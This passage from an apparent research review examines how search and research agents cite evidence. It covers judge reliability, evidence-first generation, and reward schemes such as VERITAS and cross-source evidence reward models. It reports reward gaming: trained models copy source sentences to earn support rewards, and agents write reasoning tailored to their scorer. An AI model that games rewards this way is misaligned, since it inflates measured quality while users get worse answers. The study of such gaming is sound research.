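Claims with no support scored lowest on all four platforms, and also with the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that received the 1,000 prompts. Amani and colleagues suggest that these claims probably came from the models' memory and that memory is less reliable than search. Some surely did, but others could be inferences from several pages or rest on pages that changed before the researchers collected the text. Some supported claims may come from memory too. The share of unsupported claims is therefore not an estimate of the share that comes from memory.

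The scores may also understate how accurate memory is. GPT-4o mini assigned them using web search, and it may be hard for it to confirm a true claim that appears on none of the pages an agent found. For Claude, the difference between unsupported claims and the rest was within the margin of error.

The support judgments are uncertain. Each platform had a different judge model to protect users' privacy, so some of the variation between platforms may come from the judges. On 30 test examples, the judge matched the majority of three people 93% of the time, but those people agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.17).

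### Choosing the evidence before writing

One way to tie citations to reading is to make the model select its evidence before it writes. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) introduced a three-step version. The model first copies relevant passages word for word from the documents, and a program discards any that it can't find there. The model then sorts the passages into groups, one for each planned sentence. Finally, it writes each sentence in order from its own group of passages, which becomes its citation.

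They compared this with the method of Gao and colleagues, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Human raters judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence.

| Task | Method | Fully supported | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Answering questions | cite while writing | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Summarizing several documents | evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
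| Summarizing several documents | cite while writing | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

The test was stricter for the evidence-first citations, because a sentence had to follow from a few short passages rather than a whole document. This makes the gain on questions more impressive and the loss on summaries less worrying. About 42% of the sentences that failed had partial support, and the missing detail was often in or next to the sentence the model had quoted from.

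That detail could slip in because the model's input still included the surrounding text while it wrote, with the chosen passages marked. The procedure therefore makes the model more likely to use its evidence but doesn't guarantee it. A model that already has an answer can also pick passages that agree with it, which would be post-rationalization at an earlier stage. Slobodkin and colleagues measured better support on one of their two tasks and much faster checking on both. The model probably also relies more on the passages, since it has them before it writes, but they didn't alter the passages to see whether the sentences changed.

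### Rewarding support, and how models exploit it

Developers can also train an agent to use evidence by rewarding it for doing so. Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding only correct answers didn't measurably improve citation faithfulness. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a more direct reward for research agents. A judge model compares each claim with the snippets cited for it and scores the support as 1, 0.5 or 0, as GPT-4o did in the TREC evaluation. An uncited claim earns the point only if it needs no citation. This reward tests claims against text the agent received, but like other rewards for support, it doesn't test whether that text led the agent to make the claim.

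Models can also exploit rewards of this kind. In one experiment, models rewarded for supported sentences learned to copy sentences from the passages, since a copied sentence always has support. A copied sentence also depends on its source, so such a model would do well on both support and causal use while answering the question badly. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), which reports this result, proposes giving credit only for supported sentences that the model wrote itself.

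### Rewarding reasoning that uses the search results

*Beyond Correctness* takes another approach with a training method called VERITAS, which rewards an agent for what it writes between searches. The paper defines three kinds of faithfulness: whether a search query follows from the agent's reasoning, whether the reasoning after a search uses the results, and whether the final answer follows from the reasoning. Existing agents already did well on the first, so the reward leaves it out:

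reward = 1.0 × correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning uses the results + 0.02 × answer appears in the reasoning.

A 14-billion-parameter model, trained to reproduce 24,000 judgments by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores the middle term. It agreed with a human on 91 of 100 test cases. The researchers first reward the agent only for correct answers and phase in the other rewards later.

The method was applied to Search-R1, one of the agents Khan and Bhuyan tested. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the share of reasoning steps that used the search results rose from 60.8% to 69.3%, and the share of answers that appeared in the reasoning rose from 80.8% to 87.0%. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.5%.

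The first of these gains is less certain because the same model scored the reasoning in both training and evaluation. The agent may have learned to write reasoning that this model scores highly. A version trained with only the first two rewards shows signs of this. When those rewards applied from the start rather than on the gradual schedule, it scored higher on using the results (76.6% against 69.7%) but answered fewer questions correctly (43.3% against 44.7%).

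VERITAS doesn't train citation, so it has no direct effect on whether cited sources support the claims. Its link to causal use is also indirect, because it checks only the written reasoning. The small rise in accuracy is a hint that the agent made better use of what it found. A better test would be to plant false dates in the search results before and after training, as Abbas and colleagues did with fixed passages.

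### Rewarding independent sources

An agent may read several pages and still misjudge the evidence if the pages all repeat one report. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant. All were correct, but 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to too few independent sources, often a single one. Another 12.5% ignored a conflict between the pages.

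The researchers trained a small reward model to put an answer through up to six checks in order:

1. Does the main claim cite a real page on the right topic?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
3. Do those pages have independent origins?
4. Does the answer notice any conflict between the sources?
5. Does it state their agreement accurately, or say which source holds which view?
6. If they conflict, does it give more weight to the more authoritative and recent evidence?

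An answer's score is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes every check that applies. Real answers rarely reach the last checks, so the researchers built most of the training cases by rewriting answers and adding documents. The 4-billion-parameter version gave the right score to 83.9% of 1,160 test cases.

They then trained Qwen3-8B to write answers from a fixed set of documents, using only this model's scores as the reward. On 512 questions, the average score from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in the training, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The share of answers that passed the first four checks rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

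Much of this gain came from learning to cite at all. Before training, 186 of the 512 answers failed the first check, and afterwards only 20 did. Among answers that passed, the average rose much less, from 3.88 to 4.32. If that average had stayed at 3.88, the drop in first-check failures alone would have raised the overall average to about 3.77, roughly two thirds of the full improvement. The model also got somewhat better at finding independent sources. Of the answers that reached the third check, 43% failed it before training and 35% afterwards.

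The reward improves support because an answer needs it to pass the second check. But a claim with one excellent source scores only 2, even when that source is an official record that needs no confirmation, so an agent has a reason to add a second page it doesn't need. The reward model also receives only the question, the documents and the finished answer, so it can't test whether the agent used the documents to reach its answer.
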